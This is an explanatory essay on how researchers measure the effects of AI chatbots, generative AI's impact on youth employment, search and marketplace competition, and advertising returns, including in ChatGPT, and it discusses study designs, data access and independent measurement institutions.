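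Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than the random assignment suggests. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People with the expressive voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for text. People who type to a chatbot for six minutes a day may be quite different from people who talk to one for six minutes, so adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment.

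Seven of the eleven authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, which made the product under study. Some of the methods, including the software that classified emotional content in the conversations, came from a related paper led by one of the OpenAI authors. The published results aren't favorable to OpenAI, which is mildly reassuring. But its staff helped run a study that had no group of people who stayed off chatbots, the comparison most likely to embarrass the company. The omission may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of keeping people off chatbots for a month. An independent funder could have insisted on including that group anyway.

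In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Princeton researchers Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days. They preregistered their hypotheses and published their data. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but the researchers didn't randomly assign that perception, so it may not be the cause.

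With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.1, which could still matter across millions of users, would take around 3,100 participants. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

Other experiments have had different results, largely because they compare chatbots with different things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, texting daily with a companion helped less than texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A chatbot could easily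 be better than an evening alone and worse than a friend, so which comparison matters depends on what the chatbot replaces in a user's life.

Harm that builds up over years won't appear in a trial of three or four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study didn't assign anyone to use the service, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. If people whose lives had improved were more likely to skip that survey, the service would look worse than it is. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

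None of the three longer studies described in detail here, at MIT, at Princeton and on Character.AI, can replace a trial of teenagers' safety. The MIT participants were 40 years old on average. No ethics board would let researchers give teenagers a deliberately unsafe chatbot, but a developer could randomly assign a new protection while introducing it. OpenAI introduced its teen features gradually. If it had chosen the order of accounts at random, the rollout would have been a randomised experiment at almost no extra cost.

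Such a trial would have to be enormous because severe injuries are rare. If one teenager in 10,000 suffers a serious injury during the study, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 3.5 million people in each group. Only a large developer has that many users, and it would need hospital records, with consent, to learn what happened to them. A smaller trial could measure more common outcomes, such as whether a teenager who got a referral contacted anyone. In either case, an outside body could randomly assign participants, register the analysis in advance and receive the outcome data directly. The developer would then do little more than switch the feature on.

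## Measuring effects on jobs and competition

To measure generative AI's effect on jobs, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, because they can't withhold it from half of a country's employers the way a developer can withhold a new safety feature from half its users. Comparing the number of jobs before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 doesn't isolate that effect, because interest rates, tariffs and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also changed employment in those years.

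### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a group that the technology affects and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (E_after − E_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Here E is the outcome for the exposed group and C the outcome for the comparison group. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives four hiring rates from a Statistics Canada study that can be put into the formula, all for employees aged 15 to 29.

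| Type of job | Six months before November 2022 | Six months before August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vulnerable to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% | −0.2 points |
| Low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% | −0.7 points |

The effect is −0.2 − (−0.7), or +0.5 percentage points. Taken literally, this result would mean that AI increased the hiring of young people in the jobs it is most likely to replace.

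Statistics Canada doesn't draw that conclusion, because the formula works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, lists US tariffs, immigration shocks and rapid population growth among the other forces. If these forces cut hiring by 0.7 points in low-exposure jobs, such as restaurant work, but by only 0.1 points in exposed office jobs, and AI cut hiring in the exposed jobs by another 0.1 points, the formula would still give +0.5.

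The choice of starting date can also mislead. Hiring rates in coding-intensive jobs were above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and had dropped to 2.5% before falling to 1.9% over the same period. The later drop looks like an effect of AI when seen alone, but Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

The method also gives a misleading result if the technology affects the comparison group. Imagine 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. AI eliminates 10 of the exposed jobs, and the people who would have held them find work in the other group. Employment falls 10% in one group and rises 10% in the other, so the formula gives −20 points even though all 200 people have jobs.

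### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, which runs the payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each job's tasks are to language models, then divides them into five groups.

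Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs after November 2022 and grew about 10% in the other three, a difference of 21 percentage points. The study's headline figure of 19% is the same gap calculated as a ratio. Since 0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81, employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others.

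Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% doesn't mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. Some of the growth in less exposed jobs may have come from people who would otherwise have become junior programmers or customer service agents. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between groups, but a graduate who never got a first programming job wouldn't count as having switched.

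Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. This is useful evidence against the gap being caused by a slump in exposed industries, because a slump should also hurt 45-year-olds there. However, firms in a slump often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job the most. Since the gap came from reduced hiring, the comparison with older workers can't fully rule out a slump.

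The researchers tested several other explanations, including a return to normal after a pandemic boom. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. If AI is good at what universities teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If graduates had a separate problem, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the 9-point estimate is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two figures as a range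 and call all their findings descriptive, not causal.

The headline figures from different versions of the study are also not directly comparable. The first version, in August 2025, led with a 13% decline, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The 2026 version leads with a simpler figure, 19%, without that adjustment. On the new measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points, not the 6 that comparing the headlines would suggest. The researchers explain the switch openly, but a measurement institution would do better to fix its headline measure in advance and keep publishing it.

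### Results from France, Canada and Yale

*Generative AI*, a post from the Banque de France, the French central bank, found a similar pattern in hiring. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the drop amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

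The last result compares firms instead of occupations. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and growing firms may be more likely to do so, so their growth could hide the jobs that AI replaced.

Statistics Canada studied AI's effects on hiring and job separations using data from its Labour Force Survey, a household survey, from 2006 to August 2026. It sorted jobs by their exposure to AI and by whether AI was more likely to help or replace the worker. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, even among younger workers. Its earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew in both exposed and unexposed jobs up to December 2025.

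The Bank of Canada reached a gloomier result for unemployed people, finding that those from highly exposed occupations were increasingly struggling to find work. Both findings can be true, because an overall hiring rate includes people who move straight from one job to another and can hold steady while the unemployed do worse.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracked the share of people in each type of job across the whole American workforce, and how long people from occupations exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Lab saw mostly stability and considered fears about AI and jobs "largely speculative".

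| Study | Data | Measure of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records | GPT-4's ratings of tasks, and use of Claude | Young workers' employment 19% below the pace of less exposed jobs |
| Banque de France | Hires and contract endings in France, and employment at firms | How easily AI can do or assist the tasks, and firms' reported use | Fewer permanent hires of young people, no clear difference in total employment |
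| Statistics Canada | Household survey | Exposure, and whether AI helps or replaces workers | No broad evidence of a substantial effect |
| Yale Budget Lab | US occupational mix and length of unemployment | Occupations with high exposure | Mostly stability |

### Why the results differ

The Yale and Stanford results conflict less than the headlines suggest. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, so these young, exposed workers held fewer than 6% of jobs. A 19% shortfall among them is only about 1% of all jobs, which would be hard to see in a country's occupational mix. The Stanford study also found no widespread job losses. Total employment in its sample rose about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%.

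Canada's numbers cover a wider age range, which includes many teenagers working in shops and restaurants. CSLS (2026), a report from a Canadian research centre on living standards, found that youth unemployment was concentrated among teenagers, with the rate for those aged 15 to 19 above 20% by mid-2026. Weak hiring accounted for more than 89% of the recent increase in youth unemployment. Few 17-year-olds apply for the office jobs that AI is most likely to replace, so something other than AI was probably raising their unemployment. That other cause would also have lowered hiring in the comparison group, making an effect of AI harder to find.

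The ADP data may exaggerate the American effect. They over-represent large firms and people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked them against the American Community Survey, a large official household survey then available to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2.2 in the official survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so sampling error in the survey can't explain most of the difference. The firms in the ADP sample probably weren't typical, at least during those two years.

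### What several teams add

Combining studies reduces the errors that each one makes separately but not the errors they share. If s is the typical size of the shared error and u that of each study's own error, the average of n studies has a typical error of

√(s² + u²/n)

If the error shared by all studies (s) is 4 points and the independent error in each study (u) is 6, one study has a typical error of 7.2 points and the average of four has a typical error of 5. Averaging more studies cannot bring the error below 4 points, because it does not reduce the shared error.

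ADP's unusual mix of firms is an error of the first kind. The French study doesn't share it, and neither does a 2026 study by Tucker that uses US government records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker's study as showing a consistent pattern by age and industry. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, cites other research that found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

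The most worrying source of shared error is that jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, which differ from other jobs in many other ways. For example, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes that the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate. If managers have become reluctant to train beginners over video calls, that reluctance could look like an effect of AI in every study that compares office jobs with construction jobs.

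Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI and jobs. Adjusting for remote work reduced the Stanford estimate only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the adjustment weakened the link significantly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the ADP records and still found a link, so the disagreement probably comes from the data, which a reader of only one study could not tell.

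Comparing employment with output can help with shared errors. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produces has risen. Falling demand would normally reduce both. This pattern fits an effect of AI better, although it can also occur when firms cut staff they hired during the boom.

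Critics with a stake in the answer can also contribute. Fortune (2026) reports that the first Stanford paper drew immediate objections, including from Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI. They suggested that rising interest rates might explain the decline. The Stanford team added data on how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the estimate moved from 17.9 points to 17.8. The sensitivity data predate 2020, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work, but the objection led to a test that anyone can judge without trusting Google or Stanford.

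So far, there is fairly good evidence that young people are getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

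### Payroll records and chatbot logs

The most detailed American evidence depends on ADP's willingness to share its records. Outsiders can't rerun the Stanford analysis without ADP's permission, and some of the researchers' choices are hard to judge without access to the data. For example, about 30% of the sample had no job title, and the researchers filled gaps where they could from the same worker's other records. They have released public indicators based on the data, which let others follow the trend but not check how the team calculated it.

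AI developers control even more useful data on what people do with their products. The Anthropic Economic Index reports the share of conversations with Claude that relate to each kind of work task. It also uses Claude to classify the conversations as "automative", where the AI replaces human work, or "augmentative", where it helps a person do the work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index to test whether AI caused the decline. If it did, jobs should decline where people use AI to replace work, but not where they use it to assist. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation of additional automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth, and the association was weaker for older workers. Remote work or interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

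The augmentation result differed between Anthropic's data releases. Young workers' employment rose slightly with augmentation in the March 2025 release and fell slightly in the pooled later releases, although neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The first release covered only Anthropic's consumer app, while the later ones included businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. The automation result persisted in both. But a researcher who depends on a company's index can't get new data under the old definition after the company changes it.

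Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its index separates uses of Claude that replace workers from uses that help them. It is less clear which way that interest would bias the labels, because the company's chief executive has publicly warned about the loss of entry-level jobs. An outside team could check the labels by having people classify a random sample of conversations with names removed. Even if the labels were perfect, the index would describe only Claude's users, who may differ from people who use other chatbots at work.

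OpenAI published its largest study of this kind, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025 with the Harvard economist David Deming. Software classified a sample of messages so that no person had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year. Only OpenAI could have produced that figure, which corrected a common impression that people used ChatGPT mainly for work, but it does not measure job losses.

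### The departures from OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, one of the study's authors, left OpenAI the same month. In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left in recent months. Its sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. According to WIRED, Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

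OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research about the problems. A spokesman told WIRED that OpenAI's economic research team does rigorous work on the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause, and that the company had expanded this research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

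Outsiders can't settle this dispute by reading what OpenAI has published, because the complaint is about papers that never came out. Even if every published paper were accurate, the collection could give too cheerful a picture. OpenAI could answer the charge by keeping a public register that lists each of its economic studies when it starts, with a due date for the results, so that readers could count the studies whose results never appeared.

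### Official statistics

National statistics offices have long had a version of that register. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance and normally publishes them at 8:30 a.m., so people would notice if a bad month's figures failed to appear. The bureau also publishes its methods, so it can't easily switch to more flattering ones. Career staff, not politicians, produce the numbers, and by custom the commissioner who leads the bureau sees them only once they are final.

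On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a gain of 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said the numbers were rigged and gave no evidence.

Large revisions result from the way the bureau ordinarily compiles its figures. The monthly figures come from a survey of about 121,000 employers and public agencies, some of which reply late. The bureau revises each month's figure twice as more answers arrive, then corrects the job total once a year against tax records that cover nearly all jobs. In September, after McEntarfer had gone, it published a preliminary annual correction that cut the March 2025 total by 911,000, which suggests the staff were still willing to publish bad news.

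The dismissal nevertheless showed how little protection the commissioner has. The post has a four-year term, but the president ended it early over a result. A future commissioner who expects to be punished for bad numbers may delay a change in method that would produce them. Canada protects its chief statistician better, with a fixed term and removal only for cause. A new measurement institution could adopt the same rule for its director.

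Keeping to fixed dates also requires funding. A government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month.

Even when official surveys run smoothly, they are often too small for questions about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford tried to repeat their payroll analysis with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. The survey included so few people of each age in each occupation that the results were very noisy. Payroll data can measure small groups precisely, but the firms they cover may not be representative. Using both sources lets readers see the size of each problem.

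### Proposals for better data

The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, published proposals in 2026 for measuring AI's economic effects. It wants official data to show how many firms and workers use AI, how those firms differ from others, which skills employers want, which workers are changing jobs or stuck in unemployment, and what new businesses are starting. It argues that much of the system needed to collect this data already exists, and that the government could expand current surveys, combine its administrative records, and make targeted investments in methods that work.

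In early 2026, Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France used a survey of about 7,000 firms in France to ask about generative AI. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using it, mainly in support functions. The survey measures actual use, whereas an exposure score measures only what AI could do in a job.

A statistics office could learn more by linking firms' answers about AI to the tax records of everyone they employ. It could then track hiring by workers' age at firms of every size, before and after each firm adopted AI, without needing data from ADP or Anthropic. The comparison would not be a true experiment, because firms choose when to adopt AI. But independent researchers could apply to use the same records and test each other's results, which they can't do with a private company's data unless the company agrees.

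EIG sees wide political agreement on the need for better data, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and bills from Senator Jim Banks and from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. More funding would make the surveys larger and faster, but it would not protect the person in charge of them.

### Measuring competition with browser extensions

Studies of competition also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Google handles most web searches, perhaps because people prefer it or perhaps because it is the default on their devices. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default. Google's records don't show what people would have done with a different default.

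Academics can study such companies without their consent by paying volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can record and change the web pages a person sees. The academics in the 2020 election study depended on Meta's staff to alter people's feeds, but an extension lets researchers run the experiment themselves.

Hunt Allcott and four other economists used this method for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, published in January 2025. They randomly assigned American desktop users to different conditions. Google users who had to make an active choice between search engines mostly chose Google again, and Microsoft Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers offered other users money to use Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of it, and 33% wanted to keep using it afterwards. When the researchers changed people's default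 from Google to Bing, many did not change it back.

These results suggest that habit and unfamiliarity protect Google more than the effort of switching does. A screen that asks people to pick a search engine, a remedy regulators often favour, would therefore achieve little. The economists estimate that giving people accurate beliefs about quality and removing every obstacle to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 points. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the 1.1. The 33% covers only people who took the money, and those who refused might have liked Bing less. The experiment also didn't cover phones, where many people do most of their searching.

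The same paper used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much Bing would gain from Google's data on what people search for and click. It found that sharing the data might have only a limited effect on market shares. The economists needed Microsoft's help for this part, but Microsoft would have preferred them to find a large effect, which makes the result somewhat easier to believe.

Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay used a browser extension to study Amazon, which runs a marketplace and also sells its own brands there. Rival sellers suspect it of self-preferencing, or putting its own products first. The extension recorded which products appeared in volunteers' searches and in what order. The researchers reported in 2023 that Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar visible features. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the boost a seller gets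 from paying for a sponsored listing.

The researchers could compare products only on what a shopper can see, so they can show that Amazon's brands got better positions than similar-looking products, but not why. Amazon may know, for example, that its own batteries get fewer returns than a rival's, and rank them higher for that reason.

In a later field experiment, the same researchers used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers. These shoppers generally bought products that were similar in most visible respects, and they didn't search harder or move to other shops. So in the short run, the ranking of Amazon's brands may matter more to the rival sellers who lose business than to the shoppers. The experiment couldn't measure how prices would change over several years if Amazon stopped selling its own brands.

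A measurement institution could keep a permanent panel of such volunteers and let many research teams use it. Paying 5,000 people $10 a month would cost $600,000 a year, plus the cost of maintaining the software and protecting very personal data. The panel could record what chatbots recommend on their websites and how shops rank their products. It would miss most of what happens inside phone apps, and people willing to share their browsing for $10 may not be typical. Google would also need to allow the panel's browser extension in its store, because most people use Google's Chrome browser and normally install extensions from there.

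## Measuring what advertising does, including advertisements in chatbots

Researchers can study whether anyone saw an advertisement, whether it caused sales, or whether it left the people who saw it better or worse off. Different people want each answer, and the evidence for each comes from different sources.

| Question | Who most wants the answer | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did people see it? | Advertisers, who often pay by the view or click | The platform that showed the ad |
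| Did it cause sales? | Whoever sets the advertiser's budget | The platform knows who saw the ad, and the advertiser knows who bought |
| Did it help or harm users? | Users and regulators | Shops have prices and returns, but only users know what they regret buying |

Suppose a chatbot shows an ad for $120 shoes to a runner who was about to buy an $80 pair from another shop, and the runner buys the advertised pair instead. Sales like this one, which the advertiser would not have made without the ad, are the ad's incremental effect. If the two pairs are equally good, the runner is $40 worse off. If the advertised pair prevents an injury, the runner is better off. The platform's and the advertiser's records look the same in both cases.

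Advertisers don't always press to find out what their advertising achieved. A marketing manager who spent $1 million last year has little to gain from learning that it achieved nothing. In AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026), Robert Tadros, chief executive of the agency Impressive, says agencies bought ads in ChatGPT before they could measure them because "the upside is in being first, not being efficient".

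### Small effects and noisy sales

The cleanest way to find an incremental effect is a randomised experiment that shows the ad to one group, withholds it from another and compares what the two groups spend. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of spending per person and δ is the difference the experiment should be able to detect. z₁ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

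If spending has a standard deviation of $75 a person and the ad raises average spending by 35 cents, the experiment needs about 720,000 people in each group. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples it. Detecting an effect of 7 cents would require about 18 million people in each group.

These amounts come from Lewis and Rao (2013), *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, and are typical of campaigns by large American retailers. Over two weeks the average person spent $7 with the retailer, but the standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. The ads cost 14 cents a person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, it breaks even when the ads raise sales by 28 cents a person. An increase of 35 cents gives a 25% return, so the difference between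 a very good campaign and one that only breaks even is 7 cents a person. Showing the ads to 18 million people would cost about $2.5 million, while the typical campaign cost about $100,000.

Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments with retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. Ten were large enough to reliably detect that a break-even campaign had an effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from zero, and none could do so for a 10% return. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose best estimate was a 20% profit could easily have lost 30% or made 70%.

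The problem is less severe for some advertisers. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. An advertiser can also concentrate its spending on fewer people. If it spends three times as much on each person, the same percentage return means three times as many extra dollars of sales per person, and the experiment needs only a ninth as many people. One retailer raised its spending from 11 to 39 cents a person between two campaigns, and the standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15. But the experiment then measures an unusually intense campaign, and the hundredth ad a person sees probably has less effect than the first.

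Lewis worked at Google and Rao at Microsoft when they wrote the 2013 version, and they had done much of the work at Yahoo. All three companies sell advertising, and a finding that most advertisers can't know their returns is unlikely to help them sell more. But confidentiality agreements keep the retailers' names secret, so outsiders can't ask the retailers for the sales records and repeat the analysis.

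### Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't

Many advertisers skip the experiment and compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't. Lewis and Rao quote the president of the measurement company comScore, who in 2008 called this method "straightforward" and used it to report a 300% improvement.

The method fails because advertisers aim ads at likely buyers. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 in profit. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. Suppose also that 2% of people would buy the product without the ad, but the people shown it were already 10% more likely to buy, at 2.2%. That difference is one person in 500, 12 times the effect of a break-even ad. Lewis and Rao put the ratio at 600 in a similar example, but their ratio requires a gap of 10 percentage points, far more than modest targeting would produce.

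Better statistical methods might correct for the difference between the two groups. Two studies of Facebook advertising tested this by estimating the effects of the same campaigns with and without a randomised control group.

Facebook's experiments work well for this purpose. Facebook randomly assigns everyone in the advertiser's target audience to a test group or a control group, and the ad takes part in the auction for advertising space in both. When it wins a space in front of someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead, which is the one that person would have seen if the campaign had never run. Not everyone in the test group sees the ad, so the researchers divide by the share who do:

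effect on people who saw the ad = (purchase rate in test group − purchase rate in control group) / share of test group who saw it

In a typical experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. If 1.077% of the test group and 1% of the control group buy something, the effect on those who saw the ad is 0.077 / 0.77, or 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers then ignored the control group, as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign without one. They compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, and used everything Facebook had recorded about them to adjust for their differences. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018), which covers 15 campaigns from 2015, these estimates were usually too high. In half the campaigns they were wrong by a factor of three, whichever method the researchers used.

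Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the test in *Close Enough?* on 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. Matching compares people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The machine learning method also predicts who will buy and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage increase in an action among people who saw the ad.

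| Action | Randomised experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The numbers in the version published in 2023 differ slightly, but the conclusion is the same.

Errors of this size can make a losing campaign look profitable. Suppose a shop would sell 10,000 items without ads, makes $20 on each and spends $20,000 on a campaign. If the ads actually raise sales by 5%, the shop sells 500 more items and makes $10,000 on them, so it loses $10,000 on the campaign. If it relied on an estimate of 24%, it would credit the ads with 2,400 sales and a net profit of $28,000. The shop couldn't fix this by dividing every estimate by five, because the size of the error differed greatly between campaigns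 and some estimates were too low.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistical methods. Facebook's system decides who sees an ad in billions of separate auctions, using constantly changing predictions, and it doesn't keep most of what went into each decision. Keeping it would be expensive. They doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms, which have less data than Facebook, can do better.

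### Facebook's part in the research

Two of the first study's four authors worked at Facebook, as did one of the second study's three. The two university researchers on the first study said that Facebook had not paid them and that they had no financial interest in the company.

Facebook had reasons both to withhold these results and to publish them. Inflated estimates help it sell ads, but the results also give advertisers a reason to distrust the usual methods of outside measurement firms and use randomised experiments, which on Facebook means using its own free tool. Experiments are probably the better method, since random assignment has the same advantage everywhere, but using them makes advertisers more dependent on the company they are trying to check.

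Two details in the second study show the extent of that dependence. An earlier version used 850 experiments, but by the time the researchers wanted to add the machine learning method, Facebook had deleted some of the individual records under its data rules, leaving 563 experiments they could use. (Some of these tested several versions of a campaign, which accounts for the study's figure of 663.) Facebook also disclosed in November 2020 that a bug had given advertisers incorrect results from its experiments for about a year. Random assignment did not protect the advertisers, because the error was in the results Facebook reported to them. The bug didn't affect the researchers, because they had taken their data from an earlier stage of the process.

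A back-check could catch such a fault. An outside body would pick perhaps 5% of experiments at random and recalculate their results from the original records before Facebook deleted them. It would need access to Facebook's logs and the advertisers' sales, but it wouldn't have to run any experiments of its own.

### Institutions that check audiences

Advertising already has a body that audits measurement companies, the Media Rating Council. In 1963 and 1964, a committee of the US Congress under Representative Oren Harris held hearings on whether television and radio ratings were accurate. According to the Media Rating Council's *History of MRC*, the committee preferred self-regulation with independent audits to government control. The industry responded by setting up and funding the organisation that became the Council. PPC Land's *Media Rating Council* reports that the Justice Department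 reviewed the arrangement in July 1964 and found no breach of competition law. Any body in which competitors agree on common rules risks such a breach.

The council sets minimum standards, audits measurement services against them and accredits those that pass. The Independent Task Force on Television Measurement's *Report of the Select Committee* described the procedure in 2005. A measurement company must disclose its methods to its customers and pay for the audit, but the council designs the audit and chooses the accounting firm that does it. As in the reformed Gujarat scheme, the company therefore can't choose a lenient auditor.

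MediaPost's *The MRC Vs. The JIC* explains that the council's members include television networks, advertising agencies and advertisers. Networks gain from high audience figures and advertisers from low ones, so they monitor each other, much as the Health Effects Institute's sponsors do.

The council's power has limits. In 2021 it suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after Nielsen undercounted viewers during the pandemic. Networks and advertisers kept using the ratings because they had no agreed replacement, and the council restored the accreditation in 2023. Some critics would close the council. Barrett Media's *What Should the Future of the Media Rating Council Actually Look Like?* (2025) quotes the media analyst Evan Shapiro, who thinks that in the digital era the only accreditation that matters is the one buyers give to partners they trust. That might work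 for a large advertiser with its own statisticians, but small advertisers can't audit Nielsen themselves.

In much of Europe, the buyers and sellers of advertising own the measurement together through a joint industry committee, which decides what to measure and hires a research company to do it. Britain's Barb, for example, belongs to broadcasters and the advertising agencies' trade body, and it pays research firms to record what a panel of households watches. A joint committee gives buyers and sellers a single figure to use when trading, while the American council may accredit several competing services. The United States now has a joint industry committee too, and MediaPost asks whether it is an attempt to bypass the council.

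These bodies mostly answer the first question, whether people had a chance to see an ad. Under the council's standard, an ordinary display ad on a web page counts as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second. An ad can meet that standard without anyone looking at it, and even an ad that people look at may not lead to any sales.

The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a university marketing research centre in Adelaide, Australia, comes closer to answering the second question. Companies that advertise sponsor its research on how brands grow and what advertising contributes. These sponsors can save money by learning that their ads don't work, so they have more reason than a platform to want an accurate answer. However, they have little reason to pay for a study of whether their ads lead people to buy things they later regret. Users aren't represented on the joint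 industry committees, so the third question is left to regulators and academics.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for American adults on the free version or the low-cost Go subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads. It labels ads as sponsored, displays them separately from answers and promises that they don't influence answers. At first, OpenAI didn't show ads to users it believed were under 18 or in conversations about subjects such as health and politics. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

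By the end of August, OpenAI's advertising business had tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent a business and talk to users who click on its ad.

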